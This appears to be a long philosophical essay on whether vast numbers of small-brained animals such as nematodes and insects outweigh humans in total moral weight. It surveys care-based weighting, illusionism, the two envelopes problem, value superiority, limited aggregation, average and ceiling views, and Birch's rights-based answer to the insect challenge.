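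Tomasik may eventually decide to care about both brain size and individuals. His essay on the two envelopes problem writes this as V(s) = f(s) + w, where s is brain size, f(s) is the value that comes from it, and w is a fixed value for being a whole organism. He compares this to the US Congress, where larger states get more seats in one chamber and every state gets the same number in the other. He doubts the simplest version because it would give an insect and a bacterium nearly the same value unless w were very small. The formula also makes dominance hard to avoid. If w were only a millionth of a human's value, soil nematodes would outweigh humans 54,000 to one even if their brain size added nothing.

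### What illusionism changes

Tomasik combines his view of moral weight with an eliminativist view of consciousness. In *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he recommends that we stop sorting things into conscious and unconscious and instead look at what physical systems are and what they can do. He also wants to keep our intuitive understanding of consciousness as a check on the ethical conclusions of this approach.

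His approach belongs to illusionism, a family of views on which experience has no special inner, phenomenal quality, though it seems to us to have one. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, gives the example of a punch on the nose. The victim enters a state that he strongly dislikes and has learned to call pain. Illusionists agree that this state is real, but deny that it includes a private feel beyond the bodily and mental reactions that make it up. On their view, the brain monitors these reactions and produces a simplified picture of them, much as icons on a screen stand for complicated processes inside a computer. We mistake this picture for a direct view of an inner quality.

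Pain is still bad on this view. Frankish thinks its badness lies in the reactions themselves. Pain seizes our attention, disrupts our thoughts and makes us desperate for relief, and none of this depends on a further inner quality.

The philosopher François Kammerer, himself an illusionist, thinks it is harder to leave our values unchanged. In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, he describes a man called Piotr who wakes every night to an hour of the worst pain imaginable. Piotr can't move or speak, and by morning he has forgotten everything. What happens to him seems bad because of how it feels. Kammerer then imagines Zombie Piotr, whose brain does exactly the same things without any phenomenal feel. Many people would think Zombie Piotr's nights are less bad, but if illusionism is true, all of us are like him.

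Kammerer gives illusionists three options. They can conclude that nothing has value. They can accept that real pain is bad, though probably less bad than we thought. Or they can deny that a phenomenal feel would make pain any worse, but then they have to explain away a strong intuition. Frankish takes the last option. He argues that we can imagine Piotr's pain only by remembering our own, and if illusionism is true, our own pain never had a phenomenal feel. He concludes that we are imagining the same state twice and describing it differently.

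Even if Kammerer is right that pain would be less bad than we thought, that might not affect whether minimally sentient systems dominate. Kammerer notes that someone who thinks only experiences have value could scale down the value of every experience by the same proportion. All comparisons between situations would then stay the same, and nematodes would outweigh humans by the same factor as before. The ratio would shift toward humans for someone who also values things such as knowledge or friendship for their own sake. Those things would keep their value while pleasure and pain lost some of theirs, and humans have far more knowledge and friendship than nematodes do.

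Illusionism matters more for the question of which animals are sentient. If experience involved a special inner quality, each animal would either have it or lack it. Frankish instead sees consciousness as a collection of abilities and reactions that come in many degrees, and he thinks it did not appear suddenly at any point in evolution. He wants us to ask how we should care about a creature instead of whether we should. He expects science to reveal a great deal about what animal experiences are like and whether they are good or bad, but he says no theory of consciousness can determine how much weight we should give them. Illusionism is therefore compatible with a care-based account of weight, but it does not make everything about sentience a matter of choice.

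Kammerer goes further in *Ethics without sentience*. Suppose scientists identify the brain process that we pick out in ourselves as conscious experience. Other animals will have processes that resemble it in some ways and differ in others. In some cases, even if we know everything about the animal's brain, no further fact will settle whether the resemblance is close enough, so we will have to decide whether to use the word "conscious".

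Tomasik is content to let moral feeling guide such decisions. Kammerer thinks moral status is too important to depend on an arbitrary choice of words, and concludes that ethics should not be based on sentience at all. He considers desire one promising replacement. We can define a desire by what it does, so there should be a fact about whether an animal has one. Leonard Dung has since defended the importance of sentience against these arguments, and Kammerer replied in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024).

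A desire-based ethics wouldn't obviously let humans keep the largest share of total moral weight. Kammerer mentions that on some views even bacteria have a very basic form of desire, so the population that counts could become much larger than the nematode population. But he thinks that sophisticated desires, such as a human's wish to go on caring about something, matter more than basic ones. Again, we can't find out how much more they matter by measuring desires.

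Realists about consciousness reject this approach. *Consciousness Realism*, an essay that criticises Tomasik's view, argues that whether someone is conscious, and what their experience is like, are facts about the world. An outsider's interpretation cannot change what it is like to undergo torture. This is a powerful objection to anyone who thinks we could make an animal's pain go away by redefining it. Tomasik can reply that the animal's reactions are the same whatever we call them, and that we choose only how to classify and weigh them. But if there is a fact about how much a nematode feels, people who give equal weight to equal suffering can be wrong about its moral weight, and they would have to discover, rather than choose, whether vast numbers of such animals dominate the total.

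### Why chosen weights can't be averaged

Before Tomasik saw moral weight as a choice, he treated it as an uncertain fact. In the 2009 post he supposed that 10^18 insects existed, that they had a 10% chance of being sentient, and that if sentient they suffered a thousandth as intensely as humans. They would then count for as much as 10^14 humans, compared with the roughly 10^10 who exist. He added that we should allow for the possibility that insects suffer much more than this. A 20% chance that they suffer at least half as intensely as humans is enough to raise their average intensity to a tenth of ours.

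Tomasik now thinks this kind of averaging is legitimate only when we are uncertain about facts. When we are unsure what to value, the result depends on the unit we use. Suppose you are equally drawn to two views, one on which a nematode counts as much as a human and one on which it counts for a trillionth as much. There are 54 billion soil nematodes per human. If you fix the value of a human at 1, a nematode is worth about a half on average, and nematodes outweigh humans 27 billion to one. If you fix the value of a nematode at 1, a human is worth either 1 or a trillion, which averages about 500 billion, and humans outweigh nematodes about nine to one.

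This is a version of the two envelopes problem, a puzzle in which a similar calculation seems to show that you should always swap your envelope for the other one. Tomasik argues that moral views have no correct unit. We could multiply all the values in one view by a thousand without changing what it recommends, but that view would then dominate the average. He proposes instead that we imagine a parliament in which each view has seats and the factions bargain over how to divide our efforts.

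The post *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* argues that the problem can be solved by fixing the unit relative to human welfare, which tends to favour other animals. That choice needs a justification, because in the example above the unit determines who ranks first.

If Tomasik is right, a small chance that nematodes deserve the same weight as humans cannot on its own establish that small minds dominate total moral weight. But small minds also have the greater total weight when weighted by neuron count, so a moral parliament split between neuron weighting and equal weighting would still agree on this question.

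### Can we choose weights that keep humans on top?

In principle, a care-based account allows someone to give every nematode a weight of zero. With any weight above zero, humans outweigh nematodes in total only if each nematode counts for less than one 54-billionth of a human. For insects, using the high estimate of 5 × 10^17 in the soil, the threshold is about one 60-millionth. Both thresholds are much lower than the weights Tomasik finds plausible. Even if 10,000 insects counted for only one human, insects would outweigh humanity by more than 6,000 to one.

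Anyone who picks lower weights to avoid this result may be suspected of choosing the answer first. They should at least be consistent. If a nematode counts for little because its brain is small, then brain size should matter in other cases too. For nematodes to count for less in total than humans on the basis of neurons alone, weight has to fall faster than the number of neurons. An elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, so the same rule would make one elephant count for more than three people. A rule that rose steeply enough would also make small differences between human brains matter. Tomasik notes that if weight grew exponentially with neurons, a person with 0.00001% more neurons than everyone else would outweigh the rest of humanity.

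We might avoid this by not counting neurons in the elephant's cerebellum. About 98% of its neurons are there, and some neuroscientists think the wiring is unsuited to consciousness, which might give us an independent reason to exclude them. We could also base weight on abilities such as planning and language, but then we would have to explain why people who lack those abilities don't count for less. Someone who favours humans simply because they are human avoids both problems. That position is consistent, but it has to apply whoever is stronger. Tomasik asks whether we would accept it if giants stepped on us because they couldn't be bothered to look down. Someone could consistently say yes, though few people would. He also quotes a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who worry that a powerful AI could reason about our primitive brains as we do about those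 of insects.

Consistency therefore prevents us from changing the rule whenever we dislike the result, but it leaves many rules to choose from. It also requires us to state the rule openly. On Tomasik's view, how much an animal suffers depends partly on how much its states matter to us. If he is right, the claim that humans suffer more is not an independent reason to give them more weight, though people often use it as one. Nor can we defend a low weight for insects by saying that we are only reporting how little they feel.

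Another reply is that minds differ gradually. If there is no point at which consciousness suddenly appears, it would be arbitrary to give a bee substantial weight and a slightly simpler insect none. This is a good argument against sharp cut-offs, but weight can fall very far without one. If a series runs from humans down to nematodes in 20 steps, and each animal counts for 3.5 times less than the one before, a nematode has less than one part in 70 billion of a human's weight, which is low enough to keep humans ahead. Weight could even shrink smoothly to zero before it reached nematodes. So we can accept gradual differences and still reject dominance, but we must give animals near the top of the series a good deal of weight and explain why the decline continues so steeply after that.

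The last reply is that our judgments may be self-interested. Sebo and Tomasik both suspect this, since life is easier if small animals don't matter. Apparent size also distorts our sympathy. Some military drone operators have called the civilians they killed "bug splats" because the victims looked as small as insects on the screen.

If there is no correct moral weight, it is unclear what a bias would lead us away from. The best answer is probably what we would care about if we knew more and thought longer. A person who ignores insects only because caring would be inconvenient might change their mind on reflection. But someone else might look closely at insects, consider how strange and numerous they are, and still care very little. Tomasik allows that the common intuition about small brains may simply show that many people care less about them. Bias can also lead people to give small brains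 more weight. He suggests that people who think of consciousness as an indivisible inner light find equal weight natural for that reason, and may give it up when they come to see the mind as a collection of processes.

### Does care have to add up?

How much to care about one insect and how much to care about a trillion are separate decisions, and Tomasik's arguments about brain size concern only the first. When he compares populations, he multiplies the weight of one animal by the number of animals. A care-based account permits this multiplication but doesn't require it.

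Someone could care a little about each insect, but have their total concern level off as the number of insects grew. They could then accept a generous weight for a single insect, perhaps the one in 100 that Tomasik suggests for a cockroach, and still put humans first. This seems closer to how people feel than a weight of one part in 60 million. Most of us would go to some trouble to help a beetle stuck on its back, but nobody feels a trillion times more strongly about a trillion beetles than about one.

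But our feelings may be a poor guide. Scope insensitivity also affects our concern for human victims, and most of us regard that as a failing. Someone who wants concern for insects to level off as their numbers grow has to explain why insects are different. They also have to accept that how much it matters to help one insect can depend on how many others there are, including distant insects that will never affect it.

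## Views on which many small values never add up to a large one

Several theories in moral philosophy hold that a great many small benefits or harms can never outweigh one that is large enough. These theories are about value itself, or what we owe to others, and not just about how someone's concern for insects levels off as their numbers grow. If such a theory is right, humans could come first even if each nematode had far more moral weight than the one part in 54 billion that dominance requires.

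Philosophers devised most of these theories for choices among humans, often to avoid the repugnant conclusion. The theories must also apply to animals that already exist if they are to prevent vast numbers of minimally sentient systems from dominating total moral weight.

### Goods that no amount of lesser goods can match

Derek Parfit imagined choosing between a Century of Ecstasy and a Drab Eternity, an endless life whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes. He thought each drab day would have some value, but no number of them could be as good as the century. *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) distinguishes two versions of this view. One good is *strongly superior* to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other. It is *weakly superior* if some sufficient amount of it is better than any amount of the other. If one rich human life, or even a thousand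 together, is better than any number of faint nematode pleasures, then the lives of the 8 billion people alive today would have more total value than those pleasures, however many there were.

The view is most attractive to people who think a good life contains more than pleasure. The philosopher James Griffin suggested that fifty years with close relationships, some understanding of life and a chance to accomplish something are worth more than any number of years that are barely worth living. On such a view, the pleasure a trillion insects get from sugar is worth less than one friendship.

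A superior good can have finite value. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three kinds of object worth 5, 3 and 2, in which each extra object of the same kind adds half as much as the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that these are the values of a human, a mouse and a nematode. Any number of nematodes is worth less than 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, so one human is better than any number of them. Yet three mice (5.25) are better than one human, and three nematodes (3.5) are better than one mouse.

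The difficulty appears when there is more than one human or mouse. Two humans are worth 7.5, more than any number of mice, whose total value cannot exceed 6. Two mice are worth 4.5, more than any number of nematodes. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that a similar result holds in every such series, however small the steps.

Imagine a long series of lives, from a rich human life down to a nematode's, in which each life is only slightly worse than the one before. If enough rich lives are better than any number of nematode lives, then at some step in the series, enough lives of one quality must be better than *any* number of lives that are only slightly worse. Otherwise, greater numbers could make up for the loss of quality at every step. For a million rich lives, some number of lives at the next level would be at least as good, some larger number at the level below would be at least as good as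 those, and so on down to the nematodes. The same reasoning works for any starting number, so no number of rich lives would be better than every number of nematode lives. The proof assumes that we can rank any two populations and that the ranking is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz say we can respond by giving up superiority or by accepting that it doesn't always mark a radical difference in value. They find the second response harder to believe when the steps are small changes in the intensity of pleasure, and easier when welfare has several components. So superiority fits badly with Sebo's hedonism, on which humans and ants differ only in how much pleasure they have. Another reply is that the break has no precise location. Knutsson discusses a version that uses a logic in which a sentence can be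 partly true, for instance to degree 0.85. Vagueness would explain why nobody can find the break, but there would still be a short stretch of the series over which larger numbers stop compensating for lower quality.

Superiority can also hold among bad things, as Knutsson explains in an introduction to the subject. One person's torture might be worse than any number of mild pains, so the view can apply to suffering that already exists. But it gives humans priority only if insect suffering is mild. Vinding (2022), in *Reasons to include insects in animal advocacy*, points out that one can argue from numbers without assuming that a lot of mild suffering can be worse than extreme suffering. If an insect feels agony when it is eaten alive, a believer in superiority might have to give that agony priority over any number of human discomforts.

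### Trivial claims against grave ones

Limited aggregation is a view about whom to help. On this view, we should save a large number of people from paralysis rather than one person from death, but we should save that one person rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explained the difference by saying that paralysis is serious enough to be "relevant" to death, while a headache is not. Frances Kamm argues that people who are otherwise fine have a duty to put up with a sore throat if that is needed to save someone's life.

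The best-known version comes from Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* Tomlin, in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets it out in steps that amount to the following:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to be helped.
2. Claims compete when we cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would otherwise be.
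4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. We should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Suppose a death has a strength of 100, a case of paralysis 40 and a headache 0.001, and a claim is relevant only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim competing with it. Three cases of paralysis then outweigh one death, 120 to 100. A billion headaches would add up to a million, but they don't count against a death because each one is below the threshold of 10. If saving a nematode's life benefits it less than curing a headache benefits a person, no number of nematodes can outweigh one human life.

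Unlike many theories about populations, limited aggregation applies directly to existing suffering. It has little bearing on creating lives, since a being that will never exist has no claim. It also doesn't change how moral weight is totaled, so someone can agree that nematodes have more total moral weight than humans and still think that we should save a human rather than the nematodes.

Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, proposes ignoring weak claims on the grounds that we should count a person's claim only if we could sympathise with their wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can sympathise with someone who would rather keep an arm than save a stranger's life, but not with someone who would let the stranger die to avoid a sore throat.

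In *Comparing Harms* (1997), the philosopher Alastair Norcross rejects the intuition that no number of mild headaches could be worse than one death. He builds a series much like the one from humans to nematodes. One death is less bad than some number of mutilations, which are less bad than some larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and so on through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. By transitivity, one death is less bad than some finite number of headaches. Anyone who rejects the first step, from death to mutilation, must think it worse for one person to die than for every other sentient being in the universe to be severely mutilated.

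Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches the same conclusion by comparing risks. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, since we would expect five of them to die. It also seems better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a headache for a day. So one death is better than five million headaches. This is a strong argument because most of us take small risks for comfort. A defender of limited aggregation can reply that accepting a small risk for our own benefit is different from letting one person face certain death for the benefit of everyone else.

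Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, Lives and Value*, defends superiority against Norcross, arguing from the nature of well-being that no number of headaches is as bad as losing a good life. Others give up transitivity. Eggel and Martin, in *Limited aggregation for resolving human-wildlife conflicts*, compare one case of paralysis, 1,000 broken legs and a million migraines. On a limited-aggregation view, we should probably prevent the broken legs over the paralysis, the migraines over the broken legs, and the paralysis over the migraines.

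Eggel and Martin accept a reply from the philosopher David Lefkowitz, who places harms in overlapping "orbits" and adds them up only when weighing them against harms in the same orbit. Migraines share an orbit with broken legs, and broken legs with paralysis, but migraines don't share one with paralysis. This explains why the ranking is circular, but it doesn't by itself settle which of the three to prevent when we can prevent only one.

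Joe Horton raises a further problem, which he calls a "fatal dilemma". To illustrate one side of it, suppose a lost finger is relevant to a lost arm but not to a death. We can save a thousand people's arms or a billion people's fingers, and we should save the fingers. Now suppose the option that saves the fingers would also prevent two deaths, and the other option would save one more arm. If we compare every claim with the gravest one in the whole choice, the deaths make the fingers irrelevant, and 1,001 arms can outweigh two deaths. We should then save the arms, although the other option improved by more. Versions of the view that avoid this have a different problem. Two groups of claims can each outweigh a rival group, yet the two rival groups combined can outweigh the first two combined. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, argues that this is neither fatal nor a dilemma,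 and Mann (2026) also defends the view against its main objections. Even so, the view is less simple than the judgment about headaches that makes it attractive.

### Trivial by human or by insect standards?

Whether limited aggregation blocks dominance depends on how we measure a small animal's most serious claim. Death is a very small loss for a nematode if we measure it by human standards, but a total loss if we measure it against what the nematode has. *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* (Lohmar 2025) examines this choice for species whose welfare range is at least several orders of magnitude smaller than ours.

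Lohmar considers the principle that no number of benefits can outweigh a benefit if each is tiny compared with it. On this principle, even the best we can do for any number of insects can't outweigh a human life. He then imagines a species that can be vastly better off than we can. We could give one of its members a benefit a million times greater than the greatest possible human benefit, or give a billion people that greatest human benefit. Helping the people would do a thousand times more good in total, but the principle implies that we should help the one member of the other species, which Lohmar thinks is clearly wrong.

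We could instead draw an absolute line, with the greatest human benefits above it and all insect benefits below it. Lohmar finds this suspiciously convenient, since a species superior to us would presumably draw the line above us. He also argues from fairness that if a human life always came first, we should not spend even a minute helping a bee out of a room, because enough saved minutes could eventually help a human significantly. He argues from empathy that an insect's greatest joy is significant to the insect, even if it is slight by our standards.

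The argument from empathy is open to doubt. If an insect's welfare range is tiny, its greatest joy is faint, even though the insect can feel nothing stronger. Someone who measures importance by how much a being feels can therefore keep the human standard. Lohmar's argument is more persuasive for those who care about how much of a being's possible good is at stake.

Lohmar tentatively proposes that a benefit is relevant if it is large enough either in absolute terms or relative to what the recipient could ever have. Enough bee lives can then outweigh a human life, but no number of human headaches can. He also wants enough headaches to outweigh a bee's life, and supposes that curing one headache does as much good as saving one bee. This creates another circle, in which some number of bees outweighs one human life, a larger number of headaches outweighs those bees, and the human life outweighs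 the headaches.

Once the greatest benefits to nematodes are relevant, limited aggregation adds them up like any others and no longer blocks the argument for prioritizing nematodes. Eggel and Martin reach a similar result for wild animals in general. Even assuming for the sake of argument that animals matter less than humans, they conclude that enough animals can outweigh human lives when both sides face grave harms.

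### Ceilings, critical levels and averages

Other theories change how the welfare of separate lives combines into the value of a world. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) compares many of them. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Below, *N* is the number of lives and *m* is their average welfare.

| View | Value of the world |
|---|---|
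| Total | *N* × *m* |
| Ceiling on numbers | *g*(*N*) × *m*, where *g*(*N*) rises with *N* but never passes a limit |
| Critical level | *N* × (*m* − *c*), where *c* is a fixed level of welfare |
| Average | *m* |

Ceiling views are a compromise between totals and averages. It seems better for the world to contain many happy lives than a few, but the difference between 10 billion and 20 billion may matter less than the difference between none and 10 billion. Suppose *g*(*N*) = *N* / (1 + *N*/10^10), which never exceeds 10^10. A world with only 8 billion people, each with a welfare of 1, is worth about 4.4 billion. A world with only the 4.4 × 10^20 soil nematodes, each with a welfare of one millionth, is worth about 10,000. The humans' world is far better, although the nematodes have 55,000 times as much total welfare.

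One objection is that a ceiling on the total value of happiness implies a ceiling on the total badness of misery. If enough beings were already being tortured, doubling their number would hardly make things worse. A defender could apply the ceiling only to good lives, but then the suffering of minimally sentient systems would add up without limit.

Critical-level views avoid the repugnant conclusion if the critical level, *c*, is above zero, because adding a life below that level makes the world worse even if the life is good for whoever lives it. These views are still additive, since each life contributes its own welfare minus *c*, so vast numbers of small minds can still dominate the total by making it negative. If *c* is a hundredth of the welfare in a good human life, each nematode with a millionth of that welfare subtracts almost 0.01 good human lives. Together, nematodes subtract 4.4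 × 10^18, which is over 500 million times what humanity adds.

This is an instance of the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, the claim that for any population of miserable lives, there is a worse population in which every life is worth living. One reply is to replace the critical level with a range, so that adding lives within it makes the world neither better nor worse. That would remove the huge negative total if nematodes' lives fall within the range.

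The average view is the simplest way to prevent many small values from adding up to a large one. Tarsney and Thomas imagine 10 billion people with a welfare of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. The average view favours raising the existing people, however many new ones we could create. The standard objection is that if everyone is in agony, the average view counts adding people in slightly milder agony as an improvement. A ceiling view reduces this problem only while the population is small, because it behaves like the average view once the population is large.

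None of these formulas puts humans first when the choice is about relieving existing suffering. If the number of lives stays the same, *g*(*N*) and *N* × *c* stay the same too, and the average is the total divided by a constant. Suppose we can raise either every nematode's welfare by a billionth of a unit or every human's by a tenth. The first option adds 4.4 × 10^11 units and the second adds 8 × 10^8, so the first ranks higher on the total, ceiling, critical-level and average views.

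### Why a crowded world makes the average view additive

That leaves choices about which lives to create, where the average view seems to offer the most protection. Tarsney and Thomas show that this protection largely disappears if the world already contains a large enough "background population", meaning lives that our choice doesn't affect.

Suppose *N* lives already exist, with an average welfare of *m*, and we add *n* lives with a welfare of *u*. The old total is *Nm* and the new total is *Nm* + *nu*, so the average changes by

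(*Nm* + *nu*) / (*N* + *n*) − *m* = *n*(*u* − *m*) / (*N* + *n*)

If the number of existing lives, *N*, is much larger than any number we could add, *N* + *n* is almost the same for every option. The average view then ranks options by *n*(*u* − *m*), the number of new lives multiplied by how far each one's welfare is above the existing average. This is a critical-level view with *m* as the critical level, and it is nearly the total view if *m* is close to zero.

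Suppose we can create either a million humans with a welfare of 1 each or a trillion ants with a welfare of 0.001 each. In an otherwise empty world, the average view prefers the humans, because their average welfare is a thousand times higher. But if there is already a background population of 10^20 lives with an average welfare of zero, the humans raise the average by about 10^-14 and the ants by about 10^-11, so the average view prefers the ants. Tarsney and Thomas give a formula for how large the background population must be to guarantee that the average view agrees with the additive view. In this case, it must exceed a billion lives.

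The real background population is far larger than that. Tarsney and Thomas start from at least 10^11 wild mammals alive at any time and assume that a tenth of them die each year, which gives 6.6 × 10^17 mammals over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. The same method gives at least 5 × 10^20 vertebrates over 500 million years. If animals as simple as nematodes are sentient, the background is much larger, because the soil nematodes alive today nearly equal the vertebrate total, and many generations came before them.

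Small animals also bring average welfare close to zero. Most of them die young, and if capacity for welfare falls with brain size, even their best lives contain little welfare. Tarsney and Thomas think the average may be slightly negative. The average view would then imply that adding slightly bad lives is an improvement, as long as they are less bad than the average.

So the view fails to limit the weight of large numbers in the kind of world where people would want it to. Tarsney and Thomas illustrate this with two galaxies, one whose inhabitants care about average welfare and another whose inhabitants care about total welfare. The second group creates an astronomical number of small animals with bland lives and sends the first group proof. The first group must then act almost as if they cared about total welfare too. If nematodes are sentient, anyone on Earth who cares about average welfare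 is already in this position.

A background population can greatly increase the sacrifice that the average view justifies. Tarsney and Thomas suppose that there are 10 billion people now with an average welfare of 1, and an even chance of a catastrophe that would prevent 10^17 future people from living at an average of 2. With no background population, the average view would justify each present person giving up only about two billionths of a unit of welfare to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion. With 10^13 background lives at zero welfare, the justified sacrifice is 2,000 times larger. With 10^20, it is 10 million times larger, almost exactly what the additive view recommends.

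Defenders of averages could count a small animal as a fraction of a life. Tarsney and Thomas reply that if a mouse counts as a fiftieth of a person, the mammals alone still come to about 10^16. Weighting them by lifespan and number of cortical neurons leaves about 10^13, or a thousand times the number of people alive. Much smaller weights would shrink the background population further, but defenders would then be ignoring small minds because of their low weight rather than because of averaging.

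Another option is to leave out the past and average only over lives that our choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this would have us improve our own part of history even when that made the world as a whole worse. People choosing at different times could also work against each other. Suppose Ann can create either a neutral life at 0, which will end before Bob chooses, or a bad life at −1, which will begin when Bob chooses. Bob can then create three people at 5 or one at 6. If Ann creates the neutral life, Bob ignores it and creates the one person at 6, so the average over the lives Ann can affect is 3. If she creates the bad life, Bob has to count it and gets a higher average by creating the three people at 5. Ann's average is then 3.5, so on this view she should create the bad life.

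If Ann creates the neutral life, Bob ignores it because it is in the past and creates the one person at 6, so the average from Ann's position is 3. If she creates the bad life, Bob has to include it and does better by creating three people at 5, which makes the average 3.5. Ann therefore creates a bad life only to influence Bob's choice. Both would have preferred the neutral life followed by three people at 5 to this outcome.

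There would still be a large background population if past lives were left out. Most of our choices will barely change how many wild animals live at each level of welfare over the next century, and Tarsney and Thomas conservatively put their number at 10^12 mammals and 10^14 vertebrates. The result is weaker for a choice that would affect most of the world's small animals, because those animals would no longer be part of the background. If past lives didn't count, the average view would strongly favour a world without nematodes, because removing them would raise average welfare enormously.

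### Which theories resist the result

Many other theories also become additive when the population is very large. Tarsney and Thomas prove this for ceiling views that multiply average welfare by a capped function of population size, although a high enough ceiling can mean that the effect requires a larger population. They also prove it for a wide range of egalitarian views, which come to agree with an additive theory that gives extra weight to the worse off.

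An exception is *geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism*, which ranks everyone from worst off to best off and gives each individual a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. If the fraction is 0.99, the thousandth individual has less than a ten-thousandth of the weight of the first. Human misery would take priority over nematode suffering, because a being with a tiny welfare range can't be among the very worst off. But happy humans would rank after trillions upon trillions of nematodes, so their happiness would count for almost nothing. Tarsney and Thomas also show that, if enough slightly better lives already exist, adding one excellent life can make things so much worse that no number of even better lives could compensate. They call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say it seems "crazy" to them.

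Limited aggregation avoids this problem for a different reason: it compares only the claims of those our choice affects, and animals that lived millions of years ago have no claim at stake. Some forms of superiority avoid it too. A theory could give each life one score for higher goods and another for simple pleasures, and use the second only to break ties in the first. The background would then cancel out, because it adds the same amount to both sides of any comparison. But ties in the first score would be rare, so simple pleasures and pains, including those of humans, would hardly ever affect a decision.

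Giving each kind of life its own ceiling, as in the example with humans, mice and nematodes, can also avoid the result. A world full of nematodes would already be close to the nematode ceiling, so another trillion would add almost nothing. But if the same ceiling applied to suffering, sparing a trillion nematodes from pain would also achieve almost nothing. The theory would also need a principled way to decide what counts as a kind. If every species of nematode had its own ceiling, their combined value could far exceed a single ceiling for all nematodes.

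## Views that set priorities by rights, relationships or moral rank

Adding up welfare, with or without a ceiling, may not settle whose interests come first. Most people think a surgeon must not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs, and that parents may feed their own children before strangers' children. If rights, relationships or moral rank set our priorities, small minds could have nearly all the welfare on Earth and still not come first.

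### The insect challenge

Theories of animal rights also face a problem with small animals, because a being that has rights has them even if it feels very little. Birch (2026), in *Ethics for a large sentient world*, calls this the insect challenge. Birch believes that sentience brings at least a right not to be harmed without adequate justification, and that insects are plausibly sentient. It seems to follow that we violate rights on every car journey, and perhaps whenever we eat a sprayed crop.

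Some of the benefits we get from killing insects would be hard to give up. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, most of them children under five, and the bed nets that protect people from it carry insecticide. One flea treatment for a dog may kill thousands of fleas. Insect farms kill over a trillion insects a year, and growing crops kills even more. Many of these deaths are slow. One insecticide that researchers announced in 2022 cramps the wing muscles of mosquitoes, which then starve because they can't fly.

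Birch considers four ways to combine animal rights with insect sentience and finds them all inadequate. One is to reserve strong rights for animals with complex minds. In 1983 the philosopher Tom Regan based rights on being the "subject-of-a-life", which requires beliefs, desires, emotions, a sense of one's own future and an identity that lasts over time. Insects may well fail this test, but so may chickens, cows and pigs, and people believe in animal rights in large part because they are convinced that exploiting farm animals is wrong.

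We could instead make strong rights depend on a relationship with us that wild insects lack. Birch doubts that anyone can say which relationship would matter. The philosopher Clare Palmer has argued that duties to *help* animals depend on relationships, but she doesn't extend this to duties not to *harm* them. On her account, wild insects may have a claim to our help because humans have made their surroundings more dangerous.

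Another option is to give every sentient being rights that human interests easily override. Birch thinks this would be a theory of animal rights in name only. If a herd of elephants trampled a field in search of food, nobody who believed in their rights would let the farmer shoot them all, but we do much the same to insects that eat crops.

The remaining option gives every sentient being a robust right not to be harmed, which seems to rule out insecticides. Phasing out insecticide-treated nets as malaria vaccines arrive would still lead to some children's deaths, because vaccines and nets together save more children than vaccines alone.

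### Gandhi and the duty of care

Birch looks for a solution in the work of Mahatma Gandhi. In 1926 a mill owner in Ahmedabad asked Gandhi what to do about some 60 stray dogs, several with symptoms of rabies. The owner had no reliable way to separate the healthy dogs from the infected, and Gandhi said it was permissible to kill them all. A local humanitarian league protested that this violated *ahimsa*, the Indian ideal of not injuring living beings. Gandhi defended his advice in a series of eight articles.

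His position, which he called progressive ahimsaism, starts from a general duty not to harm. We may kill to sustain our own bodies, to protect those under our care, or sometimes for the sake of the animal we kill. Killing to protect ourselves or others is still violence, so we must do as little of it as possible, and only after thinking carefully and trying every alternative. Gandhi extended the duty to plants and microbes, whereas Birch restricts it to beings that are plausibly sentient.

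On this view, a parent can hang a treated net over a child's bed without weighing the mosquitoes' interests against the child's. Birch remarks that "numbers have no role" here. The parent may kill a million insects if protecting the child really requires it. The child comes first only because the parent has a duty to care for her, not because she has a higher moral status than a mosquito. This duty holds however many mosquitoes there are, whereas if the child's priority rested on mosquitoes having a low moral weight, enough of them would outweigh her.

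An abattoir owner could exploit such a permissive rule by claiming that a duty to provide for employees requires the slaughter to continue. Birch replies that a duty of care is binding only if it comes from a role that someone sincerely trying to live less violently could take on. Running a mill passes this test because it only occasionally leads to harming animals, but running an abattoir fails because harming animals is its purpose. Birch doubts that any algorithm could settle the disputed cases.

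Western moral philosophy usually ranks these duties the other way round, so that we may not harm one person to help another. Birch thinks Gandhi took his ranking from his reading of the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture that has no authority for secular readers. Birch's secular argument for the ranking is that it gives an attractive answer to the insect challenge, though he admits this is not a decisive reason. The argument will do little to persuade anyone who would answer the challenge by denying that insects have rights.

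### Conflicting rights and the problem of scale

Pepper (2026) argues in *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures* that Birch gave up on robust rights too soon. Rights often conflict, even among humans. For example, we may have to take a stranger's car without permission to get someone to hospital. A robust right forbids harming its holder for trivial reasons, but it can give way to something as important as not catching malaria. Pepper adds that we still wrong the insects we kill, so we have a duty to look for harmless alternatives. Pepper also thinks we should avoid creating conflicts. If people stopped keeping dogs, for example, there would be less need for flea treatments.

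Pepper also objects that Gandhi's rule would be horrifying if we applied it to humans. It seems to allow a parent to kill a million children to save their own, because the parent has a duty of care only to that one child. It would also give the least protection to people whom nobody loves or looks after.

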